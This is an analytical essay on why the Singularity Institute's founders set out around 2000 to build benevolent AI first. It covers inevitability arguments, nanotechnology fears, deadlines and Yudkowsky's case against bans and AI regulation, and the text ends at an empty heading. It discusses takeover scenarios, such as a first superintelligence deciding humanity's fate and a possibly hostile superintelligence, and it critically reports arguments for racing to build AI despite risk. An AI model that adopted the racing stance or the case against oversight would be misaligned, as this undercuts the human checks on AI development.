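# Inevitability as the reason the Singularity Institute set out to build benevolent AI first

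## The Singularity Institute and its founding in 2000

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American nonprofit, in July 2000. They meant to build an artificial intelligence that would keep improving its own design until it far surpassed human beings. The organisation took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Reversing its original aim, MIRI now argues on its about page that AI development should stop until someone has worked out how to make a self-improving system safe.

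The Singularity Institute's founders began the original project because they believed that machines smarter than people were inevitable as long as civilisation lasted. They thought that only when the machines would arrive and what they would be like were still undecided, so it would be useful to get a benevolent one built first.

### The ideas they started from

A 2010 copy of the Wikipedia article *Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence* traces the institute's ideas to I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge. Good, a British mathematician, argued in 1965 that a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, would also be better than people at designing machines. It would therefore design a better machine, which would design a better one again, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". In a 1993 essay, Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction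 writer, popularised the name "Singularity" for the arrival of such minds, arguing that nobody living before it could predict what came after.

Yudkowsky used "Singularity" in much the same way, for the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. But in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) also gave a more demanding definition for the people working towards it. Their goal was at least one "transhuman", meaning here a mind beyond the human level, with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step into the future. A world with several superintelligences, none of them able to prevent a disaster, would have had a Singularity in the ordinary sense but would not have met this goal.

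His route there was a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself, so people would only have to write the first version. The program would make itself a little better at programming, the improved version would find changes that the earlier one could not, and the cycle would repeat until the program passed human ability.

The cycle of self-improvement might not continue. Progress would speed up if each improvement made the next one easier, but level off if good improvements became scarce faster than the program got better at finding them. A "hard takeoff" is the fast case, in which the program goes from roughly human level to superintelligence too quickly for rivals or governments to respond.

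In 2000, Yudkowsky most feared molecular nanotechnology, which means manufacturing with molecule-sized machines that would put atoms where a designer wanted them. If such machines could also copy themselves, a country or a small group could produce huge quantities of weapons at very little cost. In the plan, Yudkowsky called AI the best candidate for creating the Singularity and nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He therefore wanted AI to come first, and set a target date of 2010, or preferably 2005.

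### The Extropians

The Singularity Institute's founders came from the mailing list of the Extropy Institute, a group interested in emerging technologies, life extension and the future generally. *Next Steps*, the letter announcing the Extropy Institute's closing, says that Max More and Tom Bell started it in 1990. Its members were transhumanists, people who think that technology can and should take humans beyond their present biological limits. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a double feature on the extropians*, describes them as techno-optimists and libertarians. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* repeats Wikipedia's list of notable subscribers, which includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to popularise nanotechnology.

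These people argued about the Singularity for years before anyone proposed to build it. In September 1998 they held a long debate on Vinge's version. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) preserves parts of it. Hal Finney, a programmer, suggested in the debate that laboratories might produce ideas much faster than society could absorb them. Some people would then push ahead while others held back, a strain he called "social shear".

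Yudkowsky was born in September 1979 and was mostly self-educated, according to a mirror of a later Wikipedia article, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He wrote the first version of "Staring into the Singularity" at 17. In a 1999 message headed *LIST: Singularitarians*, he passed on three complaints about the Extropian list: it had too little discussion of what to do now, the people talking had no resources to do anything, and too many posts were poor. He opened his own restricted list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the Singularity about "as fast as possible".

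His rules for the new list excluded discussion of whether a future was desirable in principle, and allowed only brief mentions of philosophy, ethics and morality. Members had to offer time, brains, influence or money. He expected to relax the standards for any millionaire who thought he or she might be interested, since the group had more brains than money. His later definition in *The Singularitarian Principles* was similarly activist. It described a Singularitarian as a "friend, advocate, defender, and agent" of the Singularity, though that support could be limited to a particular kind of Singularity.

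Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Yudkowsky had both been on the Extropian list for several years and met there, according to a copy of the institute's Wikipedia article that a blogger posted under the heading *Yudkowsky* (2005). The article leaves out Sabine Atkins, then Sabine Stoeckel, whom the institute counted as the third founder.

### From a plan to a nonprofit

In *History of ExI and Foresight?* (September 1999), Yudkowsky asked whether anyone knew how the Extropy Institute and similar organizations had begun. He wanted to know who the early funders were, how the founders had incorporated, and what their charters contained. He added that people could guess why he was asking, but should not take his questions as a promise.

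Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity* to the Extropians on 1 January 2000, in a message titled *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000). The plan ran to about 400 kilobytes of text and covered technology, publicity, funding and the choice of a board of directors. One part called for a nonprofit "Singularity Institute". Yudkowsky argued that work goes faster when people do it full-time, that renting a supercomputer for the final program would be expensive, and that sympathisers needed somewhere to send money, preferably with a tax deduction. He expected to begin with one or two developers and grow to a couple of dozen staff once a major sponsor appeared. He thought that level of funding could probably reach the Singularity, given unlimited time.

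Sources disagree about the day the institute was founded. The 2005 Wikipedia copy gives 22 July 2000, in Atlanta, Georgia. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives 27 July, citing the institute's own "About" page for the date of incorporation. The line Timelines quotes from the institute's tax return for 2000 gives only the month. 27 July is preferable because it comes from the institute itself, while the encyclopedia article was written five years later. The founders may have taken some earlier step on the 22nd, in which case each date would be correct for a different event.

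People on the mailing lists were not sure what the new institute would do. In early September Natasha Vita-More, a fellow transhumanist, asked whether it meant to produce research about the coming Singularity or to "exercise a belief system". "Neither," Yudkowsky replied. "We're here to build the superintelligence." He claimed that the founders' analysis had shown this was significantly more promising than any other course, and that time was valuable. Atkins (2000), signing as the institute's director, quoted the exchange and added that the futurist John Smart was already working on "the other stuff", meaning spreading the idea, holding conferences and doing research on the Singularity.

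In *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, Yudkowsky (2001) told supporters on 8 April 2001 that the institute was now a tax-exempt public charity and could take deductible donations by cheque or PayPal.

The Institute was tiny for an organisation with such a purpose. Its research staff in the early years was essentially Yudkowsky, and much of his support came from the Atkinses, who had to stop in November 2002 because of personal financial troubles. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that he had been living on a fellowship of $24,000 a year and rent-free housing on the couple's property. He estimated that replacing both would cost about $32,000. An earlier donor had covered four more months. After that, he would use up his savings and then look for a job that left him enough energy to do some of the work, which he said he would count as a failure.

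Brandon Reinhart, an outsider, went through the institute's tax returns for *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). He found that it paid Yudkowsky in research grants from 2002 to 2005 and reported that no public funds went into them, since he was also an officer. The institute did not hire a second full-time employee until March 2004, and it listed a balance of a little over $32,000 at the end of that year.

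The founders proposed to overtake every other AI project in the world, but for the first few years they had roughly one salary between them. This does not refute their reasoning, because they thought the hard part was designing the seed and that a small private team might manage it.

### What was the institute for?

Accounts of the institute's founding goal conflict. Timelines reports that the tax forms for 2000 to 2006 gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly", with a capital F, was the founders' technical term for an AI designed to be benevolent and to stay benevolent as it rewrites itself. According to the forms, then, safety was part of the project from the first year. MIRI's history of itself instead gives the founding goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI", and says that Yudkowsky realised at some point between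 2000 and 2003 that it would be a problem to align such an AI with human values (to get its goals to match what people want).

Yudkowsky's writing from the time gives some support to each. The aim of the 1999 list was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible, and ethics was off its agenda. In his reply to Vita-More, he promised a superintelligence without saying what sort. But in an April 2001 notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, Yudkowsky (2001) listed Friendly AI among the Singularity Institute's subjects of study and reported that it was starting to press the idea on other AI projects. He wrote that its long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first transhuman AI. That June the Singularity Institute published his book-length *Creating Friendly AI*.

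The two accounts may both be at least partly right. *The Plan to Singularity* treated speed as a safety measure, because Yudkowsky feared that a nanotechnological war would come if AI arrived too late. Someone who believed this could want both to accelerate AI and to save the world, and would see a conflict between those aims only if the AI itself looked dangerous.

### The argument in four premises

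Pieced together from these documents, the case for building runs as follows.

1. **It is coming anyway.** Unless civilisation collapses first, somebody will create a superintelligence.
2. **It cannot be stopped.** Laws, treaties and voluntary restraint may delay the work or move it elsewhere, but they will not end it.
3. **The first one decides the outcome.** The first AI to pass the human level will gain such a lead that its goals settle what happens to everyone else.
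4. **We can build a good one.** A small group can make a superintelligence that is benevolent, and can finish before anyone makes a harmful one.

If all four premises are true, building benevolent AI first looks like the best use of anyone's time. The 2005 Wikipedia copy gives a shorter version, in which the institute's goal follows from the belief that a Singularity is likely and that its result depends heavily on how the first smarter-than-human AI is made. It leaves out the premises that stopping is impossible and that the founders could succeed, both of which the argument needs.

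A technology that is coming by default may still be preventable with a determined effort, so "coming anyway" is a weaker claim than "cannot be stopped," though the two are easily confused. If governments could halt the research, a halt might be safer than a race, which is roughly MIRI's position today. The claim about the first AI gives a special reason to hurry. Without it, a benevolent system could arrive second, or alongside several others, and still do good.

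Of the four claims, only "we can build a good one" is about the founders themselves, so forecasts about computers or governments cannot establish it. If it is false and the other three are true, a group that wins the race brings about the outcome it was trying to prevent, and does so sooner than anyone else would have.

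## Why the founders thought superintelligence would come anyway

Yudkowsky believed that somebody would build a superintelligence if enough people lived long enough to do it. But in 1999 and 2000 he thought that people would very likely destroy the world, or most of it, within about fifteen years, so he was in a hurry.

### Inevitable if anyone survives

In April 1999 Lyle Burkhead, a subscriber to the Extropian list, asked whether the Singularity was inevitable. Yudkowsky replied that it was "absolutely contingent." He said there would be no Singularity if self-copying machines consumed the planet, but he thought it would eventually occur if anyone survived. If it never occurred, he expected someone to eventually blow up the planet. He saw no other realistic stable states.

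In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to disasters short of extinction. He expected a nuclear war to set humanity back ten or fifty years, after which people would be in much the same situation again. He thought even a small colony in space would eventually build an AI: "Given enough time, someone will code an AI." He suggested that the institute might pay for a paper on what such a colony would need and store a record of AI research where it would survive a nuclear war.

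In October 1999 Yudkowsky argued that someone was bound to bring about the Singularity because AI and nanotechnology would both keep getting easier to build until one person could build either. Profit, idealism and general technical progress all pushed in the same direction. Preventing the Singularity would require everyone to hold back forever, since a single success would be enough to cause it. Even if the chance of success were only 2% a year, it would be about 87% over a century.

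The same reasoning applies to destroying the world, which is why he saw two possible endings. Suppose that each year there is a small, constant chance *s* that someone creates the Singularity and a small, constant chance *d* that someone ends civilisation for good. In the long run one or the other is certain, and the chance that the Singularity comes first is roughly

*s* / (*s* + *d*)

If *s* is 2% and *d* is 4%, the Singularity comes first one time in three. Doubling *s* or halving *d* raises that to one in two. Yudkowsky did not write this formula and the numbers are only illustrative, but it fairly models how he could call the Singularity contingent and also expect it of any civilisation that lasted.

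In this model, inevitability is no reason to hurry. If *d* were close to zero, the Singularity would come first however slowly people worked. Yudkowsky accepted this in a March 1999 message, which the satirical Effective Altruism Forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes. Speaking as an altruist, he wrote, "I don't care whether the Singularity is now or in ten thousand years". He was rushing because humanity might wipe itself out in any year of delay.

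In *The Singularitarian Principles* he also called the Singularity a natural event, one that happens because people make it happen, and reserved the word "destiny" for things that happen whatever people do. On this view, somebody will almost certainly act, but any particular person's work can still change when the Singularity happens and who brings it about.

Others shared Yudkowsky's premise without his sense of emergency. In October 2000, one subscriber wrote on the list that the approaching Singularity scared them and that they would probably lobby to prevent or safely delay it if there were a viable way. Seeing none, they planned to be an early adopter. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, still called it the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future. That is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's, since "most likely" allows for a future with neither a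 catastrophe nor a Singularity.

The philosopher David Chalmers described a future in which people are able to create superintelligence but choose to restrict or slow the work. Shulman (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, discussed this possibility but noted that a lead in AI might give a state a military advantage. If humanity could maintain such restraint indefinitely, that would be a third stable state, so Yudkowsky's claim that there are only two endings depends on his separate argument that bans would fail.

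### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky wrote in the plan that he projected nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world if nobody intervened. He thought deliberate war was far more likely and far more deadly than "grey goo", the danger most people had heard of, in which self-copying machines escape by accident and consume everything. In his view, nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that had helped to keep the peace, and nanoweapons would lack them.

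One paper he cited for this was *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud, which the Foresight Institute published on its website. Gubrud argued that nuclear explosives had produced a stalemate, but that self-copying factories would make a confrontation between rough equals unstable. Each side would feel pressure to start a full-scale build-up before the other did. Once both had armed and their forces were in close contact at sea and in space, whoever struck first would have an advantage.

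Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, imagined what would happen if Zyvex, a company trying to develop nanotechnology, succeeded. The American government would confiscate everything unless Zyvex kept the work secret until it could fight the government and win, which he thought fairly unlikely. The government might conquer the world with the confiscated technology. Or the secret might get out, and another country might launch a nuclear strike while it still could. He expected either a dictatorship or a nanowar.

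He also guessed how soon other developments would follow the first working nanotechnology. Military goo would take three months and spaceships six months. Shields against ordinary grey goo would take a year, a lunar colony two years, and "uploading" (copying a human mind onto a computer) four years. He thought shields against military goo would never exist. Under this timetable, the weapons would come before any means of defence or escape.

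Yudkowsky feared slow progress in nanotechnology more than fast progress. In January 1999 he wrote that if the first version were all-powerful, whoever had it could take over the world without much fuss. A primitive first version, which he expected, would lead to competition and to wars with half-finished weapons. That September he said that whoever got nanotechnology first had a responsibility to stop it spreading "by any means necessary". He added that he really wanted AI, which would make such policing unnecessary.

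Some subscribers found this far-fetched. In a message that Yudkowsky answered that September, a chip designer pointed out that software lagged years behind hardware and called it absurd to expect nanotech death machines within days. Yudkowsky agreed that the state of programming was hideous, but this didn't reassure him, because a slow start was the case he feared most. Billy Brown, another regular on the list, thought humanity had a very good chance even without early AI, because he expected the technologies to arrive gradually enough for people to cope. He still wanted faster progress, since people would keep dying until someone achieved practical immortality.

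Brown's doubt was reasonable. In the plan, Yudkowsky admitted that he had difficulty picturing the specific descent into chaos, and that he could not find an account of the stages of nanotechnology or what it could do at each. His detailed forecast was also milder than his summary of it. He thought most of the Earth's population would probably be casualties and saw a "significant probability" of extinction. If some people survived the war, then by his own reasoning the Singularity would still come later. So many of the outcomes he was trying to prevent involved billions of deaths and a long delay, and only some involved the permanent loss of the Singularity.

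Yudkowsky did not think that controlling nanotechnology was an alternative to AI. In a March 2000 message to someone working to prevent a nanowar, he wished them luck but called the task hopeless in the long run (Yudkowsky, 2000). He asked them to try to hold off war for a couple of years after the invention of nanocomputers, which are computers with molecule-sized parts, and to get those machines to him and three established AI researchers, Douglas Hofstadter, Douglas Lenat and Hans Moravec. He wanted at least 10^17 operations a second, or 10^21 if he had to rely on brute force. His request matches a fallback in the plan, in which the institute would design a crude seed AI in advance and run it as soon as powerful enough hardware existed.

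### How he set the deadline

Yudkowsky dated each technology in "CRNS" time, which Yudkowsky spelled out in September 1999 as "Current Rate No Singularity". A CRNS date is when a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and none of the other technologies on his list came first. The restriction matters because nanotechnology would speed up almost everything else. The plan contains these dates:

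| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier (even odds) |
| First adults re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands linking a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| First contributions from people with brains modified in childhood | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Uploading everywhere | 2060 |

Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive ten years after nanotechnology if nobody sped it up. To arrive before nanotechnology, it had to come at least ten years sooner, so he set a target of 2005 to 2010. He thought this was plausible because AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate. He put uploading thirty years behind nanotechnology and thought it much harder to speed up, which made it basically impossible for uploading to come first. People who preferred a superintelligence that began as a human being therefore had no realistic way to get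 one in time.

These dates were weakly supported. For nanotechnology, he started from a 1995 *Wired* article in which Eric Drexler predicted it would arrive in 2015. He combined that with other experts' guesses and adjusted for later news, which gave him a 95% chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and even odds by 2012. He then moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier because of reports of breakthroughs and large investments. The AI date was his estimate of how long other researchers would take if, as he told the list, "I'm not running things".

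Yudkowsky had once attributed the 2040 date for uploading to a paper by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle. When a subscriber called den Otter pointed out in August 1999 that the paper contained no such estimate, Yudkowsky looked again and agreed. He still thought he had seen 2040 somewhere, and the figure went into the plan a few months later.

The deadline was thus the gap between two guesses, and Yudkowsky knew it might be wrong. He wrote in the plan that AI and nanotechnology were equally likely to progress more slowly, but that nobody could count on having until 2020. Planning for an early date is sensible if missing the deadline would be fatal and hurrying does little harm, but hurrying could do great harm if it made an AI more likely to turn out hostile.

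In January 2000 Yudkowsky described 2010 as a deadline by which AI would probably have to be ready, but "not the most likely date". That October, the institute's introduction to the Singularity, which *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* reproduces, forecast that transhuman AI would arrive between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", depending heavily on funding.

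Yudkowsky explained why his predicted date had changed in January 2001, after a reader remembered him giving 2035 and then 2025. Mainly, he believed he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000, and nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected. Finally, he had begun to ask how soon he needed to get things done if he wanted to finish before the Singularity, which is useful for planning but isn't evidence about when AI will arrive.

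### The decision rule

Yudkowsky called his method for choosing between futures "navigation". To value an action, the navigator lists the possible futures, multiplies the probability of each, given that action, by how good it would be, and adds up the results:

value of action *A* = sum over futures *F* of (probability of *F* given *A*) × (value of *F*)

The navigator then takes the action with the highest total. Economists and philosophers know this as maximising expected value.

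In the example Yudkowsky used, action 1 leads to nanowar with probability 30% and to the Singularity with probability 50%. Action 2 leads to nanowar with probability 20% and to the Singularity with probability 45%. He did not put values on the outcomes. Let the Singularity be worth 1, nanowar minus *L*, and anything else 0. Then:

- Action 1 is worth 0.50 − 0.30*L*.
- Action 2 is worth 0.45 − 0.20*L*.

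Action 2 is better when 0.10*L* is more than 0.05, that is, when *L* is more than 0.5. Someone who thinks a nanowar is at least as bad as the Singularity is good should therefore choose action 2, which lowers the chance of a Singularity by five percentage points but lowers the chance of a nanowar by ten. At *L* = 1, the totals are 0.25 for action 2 and 0.20 for action 1. At *L* = 10, they are −1.55 and −2.50.

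Yudkowsky said he had never done the arithmetic for a real decision. He thought that estimating the quantities to within a factor of ten was enough to give clear advice, and that if small changes in the model altered the advice, navigation was the wrong skill for that decision.

The example gives a value of zero to futures with neither a nanowar nor a Singularity, which have a 20% chance under action 1 and a 35% chance under action 2. That treats these futures as final, but Yudkowsky thought that only the Singularity or destruction would last. Suppose that a fraction *q* of these futures eventually reaches the Singularity and the rest end in destruction. The total chance of a Singularity is then 0.50 + 0.20*q* under action 1 and 0.45 + 0.35*q* under action 2, so action 2 is better whenever *q* is more than a third. *L* no longer matters, because with only two endings, the best action is the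 one that makes the good ending more likely, however bad the other one is.

This helps explain why he refused to be choosy about what kind of Singularity he got. In the plan, he argued that people who would prefer uploading to AI should not sabotage AI projects, because fighting among the people working towards a Singularity would make every version of it less likely and a nanowar more likely.

A Singularity could kill everyone. In March 1999 den Otter accused Yudkowsky of overestimating nanotechnology, which he called fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, and of underestimating "Powers", the list's word for superintelligences. He thought a rational person should do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself. Yudkowsky replied that if everyone reasoned like this, they would all sabotage one another, and no individual could have more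 than a one in a hundred chance of winning. He concluded that people would do best to create an AI as fast as possible, "almost regardless" of whether it was more likely to be hostile or benevolent.

Yudkowsky did not claim to know how a Power would treat people. He called it a "fifty-fifty coinflip" that month, in a passage Brown quoted, and in October he put humanity's chance of surviving a Singularity between 10% and 60%. He thought the coin flip was worth taking because it was about ten times as likely, in his view, to end well as all the other routes combined.

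By 2001 Yudkowsky had a better argument for developing AI before nanotechnology, which was that success with AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI. He wrote in *Creating Friendly AI* that AI was the only one of the dangerous technologies that could have a conscience, and that a Friendly AI would help with whatever came next. Nick Bostrom made much the same case in 2002. He wrote that the dangers of superintelligence are ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what", so it is better to face them while there is still something to gain from having a superintelligence.

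A little algebra brings out the condition hidden in this. Let *n* be the risk that nanotechnology destroys everyone if AI does not come first. Let *a* be the risk from an AI that someone builds early, and *b* the risk from one that someone builds later. If a Friendly superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology, building early is better when

1 − *a* > (1 − *n*) × (1 − *b*)

If the two AI risks are equal, as Bostrom's wording suggests, building AI early is always safer. If waiting makes AI safer, the answer depends on *n*. With *n* at 95%, the right-hand side cannot be more than 5%, so even Yudkowsky's lowest figure for surviving a Singularity, 10%, favors early AI. If *n* is only 5% and a later, more careful AI would carry a 20% risk, the right-hand side is 76%, and even his highest figure, 60%, favors waiting. His case for speed was sound on his own estimates, but it depended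 on nanotechnology being both near and very deadly.

### What became of the nanotechnology forecast

The year 2020 passed without the self-copying machines Yudkowsky had in mind, so the outcome fell outside the range to which he had given a 95% probability. *Singularity, part 4*, a Foresight Institute essay on when the Singularity might happen, guessed that a well-funded effort along many paths at once might produce limited laboratory prototypes in a decade. It predicted that there would be no such effort, and so gave 2030 or even 2040 as a better estimate. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had counted announced investments as a reason to expect nanotechnology sooner.

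Critics have since used the forecast to judge Yudkowsky's later ones. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, listed it among several predictions that he considered wrong or overconfident. Some readers objected that this was like digging up someone's silly high-school essay, and Yudkowsky has disowned what he wrote before 2002. Garfinkel rejected the comparison, replying that few people that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years of their working lives on it. But he conceded that he had cherry-picked his examples and had not shown how much weight they should carry against Yudkowsky's early insights about AI.

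The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) also gives a cruder version of the forecast, in which Yudkowsky claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The plan gave the technology roughly even odds of existing by 2010, and in March 1999 Yudkowsky had expected nanowar "before 2015".

The satire on the Effective Altruism Forum criticizes something different, which is letting enormous stakes make up for a tiny probability. It multiplies 10^52 possible future lives by a 10^-40 chance of saving them, gets a trillion lives, and concludes that at $3,000 a life, donors should spend $3 quadrillion on rushing to build friendly AI. Yudkowsky thought the probabilities were large, and his mistake was more ordinary. He multiplied correctly, but one of his numbers was badly wrong.

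None of this weakens the conditional claim. If the world is less likely to destroy itself than Yudkowsky thought, then *d* is smaller and a Singularity is more likely in the end. But the failed forecast removes the 2010 deadline, and with it the main reason for accepting even odds. AI has also advanced far ahead of nanotechnology, as Yudkowsky wanted, but without the seed AI he thought this would require.

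### Why he thought waiting would make AI more dangerous

Without the deadline, an obvious alternative is to wait until someone knows how to make AI safe. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky gave a reason against waiting that didn't depend on nanotechnology. He started by saying it was safe to assume that computing power would increase over time. In March 2001, a single chip performed around a billion operations a second, and that figure doubled about every two years.

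Yudkowsky pictured the intelligence a researcher would need to create AI as a line that falls year by year, because better hardware makes the problem easier. Below the line are peaks, one for each AI project, and abler projects have higher peaks. AI arrives when the line touches the highest one. The usual picture was a rising curve of computing power, with AI arriving when the curve crossed the level of the human brain.

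Faster hardware does not obviously make it easier to give an AI good goals. Yudkowsky thought that this depended on architecture, content and depth of understanding, so inventing a theory of Friendliness would take as much intelligence as before, while building an AI would take less and less. If inventing the theory takes 70 on some scale of ability, and AI is first built when that takes 90, anyone who can build it can also make it Friendly. But if nobody succeeds until building AI takes only 50, people with abilities between 50 and 70 can build an AI that they do not know how to make safe.

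He thought the danger would grow with computing power. With enough of it, any good hacker might be able to create an AI. With a single computer a thousand times as powerful as a human brain, or a global network a million times as powerful, someone might create one by accident. Programmers could also let minds evolve by trial and error instead of designing them, which he expected would make Friendliness harder to achieve. A project that skipped Friendliness would then finish first. He wrote that humanity might survive ten leading projects "but not a hundred". More computing power would also make a hard takeoff faster once it began. He concluded that it would be best to create Friendly AI shortly after AI first became computationally feasible.

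This is a better argument than the one from nanotechnology, and part of it has held up, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability has kept falling. But the first people able to build an AI may not be able to make it Friendly. That would require both tasks to take the same talent, and the builders to care about Friendliness. Yudkowsky recognized this problem. He listed the intelligence needed to accept that Friendliness is necessary as a separate item, and he only "hopefully" expected the cleverest builders to know more about Friendliness than he did. He also allowed that money might matter more than intelligence, in which case safety would depend on how widely AI researchers had accepted a workable theory.

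He also measured the difficulty of Friendliness against computing power, but a decision to wait depends on how that difficulty changes with time. Research can make a hard problem easier. He expected to improve on *Creating Friendly AI* himself "with time and experience", and a researcher who can start from a finished theory needs less genius than the one who invented it. Waiting is harmful only if hardware makes AI easier more quickly than research makes Friendliness easier, and he didn't estimate how quickly a theory of Friendliness would mature.

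The argument also counts only against safety-minded researchers stopping work while chips keep improving, because AI then becomes easier to build and less careful people can build it. If the chips stopped improving too, AI would become easier to build more slowly, and the theorists would gain time. Yudkowsky also opposed slowing the chips, but there he relied on his first argument, that slower computing would delay Friendly AI relative to the other dangerous technologies, of which he feared nanotechnology most.

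## Why they thought AI could not be stopped

If everybody stopped working on AI and on faster chips, no careless project could get ahead of a careful one. Bill Joy proposed something close to such a halt in April 2000, three months before the Singularity Institute was founded, and Yudkowsky replied with his case against bans.

### What Bill Joy asked for

Joy was a founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, and had worked on the Unix operating system and the Java programming language. In his *Wired* magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his worries to a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people were going to become robots or merge with them. Joy came to expect computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot by about 2030.

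He feared three technologies: genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, by which he meant intelligent machines generally. A microbe or machine that copies itself can turn one accident into a global disaster, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He also thought individuals or small groups would be able to misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, while nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information.

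Joy considered two other responses before he settled on a ban. Leaving Earth would abandon most people, and the danger would probably follow the ones who left. Defensive shields, such as a nanotechnological immune system for the planet, might malfunction and attack the living things they were supposed to protect. He thought the only realistic choice left was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

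Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The United States had reasoned that such weapons are hard to invent but easy to copy, so inventing them would arm its enemies. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy wanted similar inspections for the new technologies, but on a much larger scale, and they would have to cover computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would need new protection for their trade secrets. Scientists would adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report people who broke it.

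Joy knew the difficulties. The US Senate had just rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests, companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and nobody could easily separate civilian from military uses. He did not say which research should stop first or what to do about a country that refused.

That October, Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that the technologies were inevitable, and he recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Yudkowsky agreed that they were inevitable but thought that official oversight would do harm too.

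### No "we" to decide

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky objected that Joy kept writing about what "we" must give up, as if humanity could act as one. If "we" could decide not to develop AI, he wrote, "we" could more easily end world hunger or turn every country into a liberal democracy. The most he could imagine was a ban by the United States and most other nations.

Under that ban, he argued, computers would keep improving. Since he thought better hardware made AI easier to build, AI would come within reach of countries outside the ban, then of smaller groups, and then of "a lone hacker in a basement". Eventually somebody might create an AI by accident. To prevent this, the ban would have to cover computer chips as well, which he took to mean a planetwide shift away from computing. Before he believed anyone could manage that, he wanted to see them rid the world of nuclear weapons as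 a test case, since those have few or no civilian uses.

He thought some bans could work. Opponents of cloning or genetically modified food may be content if the technology stays rare, and he thought a backlash might keep human cloning secretive and expensive. But he called AI and nanotechnology "catalytic" technologies, for which a ban fails if anyone succeeds in developing the technology even once.

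The comparison with world hunger is weaker than it looks. Ending hunger takes work and money from people who are not hungry, while a ban on AI requires people to refrain from something that few of them could do anyway. People can also refrain without making a collective decision. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gave the example of eating sand, which almost nobody does because almost nobody wants to. If an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else, building one is against their interests too, and good information about the danger could achieve much of what a ban would.

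Nuclear weapons are an imperfect test for the same reason. An arsenal protects its owner from rivals, so a government may keep one while wishing that nobody had any. A superintelligence that nobody can control would protect no one, which gives people a reason not to build it. But that reason only deters people who understand the danger, and Yudkowsky's lone hacker could build one because he misjudged it.

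Yudkowsky suspected that bans appealed to people who found every risk of extinction equally intolerable. Such people might reject a plan with a 20% risk in favor of one with a 5% chance of escaping the danger and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk. The second plan's total risk is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, more than four times as high. But Yudkowsky chose these numbers himself, and he and Joy disagreed about whether a ban resembles the second plan.

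### Why he distrusted regulators

Yudkowsky thought the most advanced AI project would usually have the smartest researchers, who would be the most likely to get Friendliness right. He believed regulation would replace their judgement with whatever a committee found plausible. Every mandatory feature he had heard proposed was supposed to be "unbreakable" or "absolute", much like the laws governing Isaac Asimov's fictional robots. He thought these proposals wrongly assumed that an AI would have a human desire for dominance that its makers had to suppress. His own design let the AI revise itself and treat its programmers' statements about its goals as evidence, and he expected regulators to see these features as loopholes.

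Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could check compliance with a Friendliness law. The Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology recommended that self-copying machines encrypt their blueprints, so that any copying error would scramble them. An inspector can easily check for that, but could hardly tell whether an AI's programmers had been honest with themselves about their reasons for teaching it something. Yudkowsky compared a Friendliness law to one requiring modular code, meaning code in cleanly separated parts. Programmers who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular.

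Yudkowsky acknowledged that a review board would do some good if at least one of the leading projects was less competent than the board. He thought the disruption to all the others would probably outweigh this benefit. But the more leading projects there are, the more likely it is that at least one is less competent than the board, and he believed that a single bad AI could end the world. If so, even a mediocre board might be worth considerable disruption.

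His objections work best against rules that certify an AI as safe. Someone who only wants to slow the field down, for example by limiting the supply of chips, does not need a theory of Friendliness. Grace argued that ignorant regulation slows things down all the time, usually by accident, because obstructing something takes much less understanding than making it work.

### Selective support

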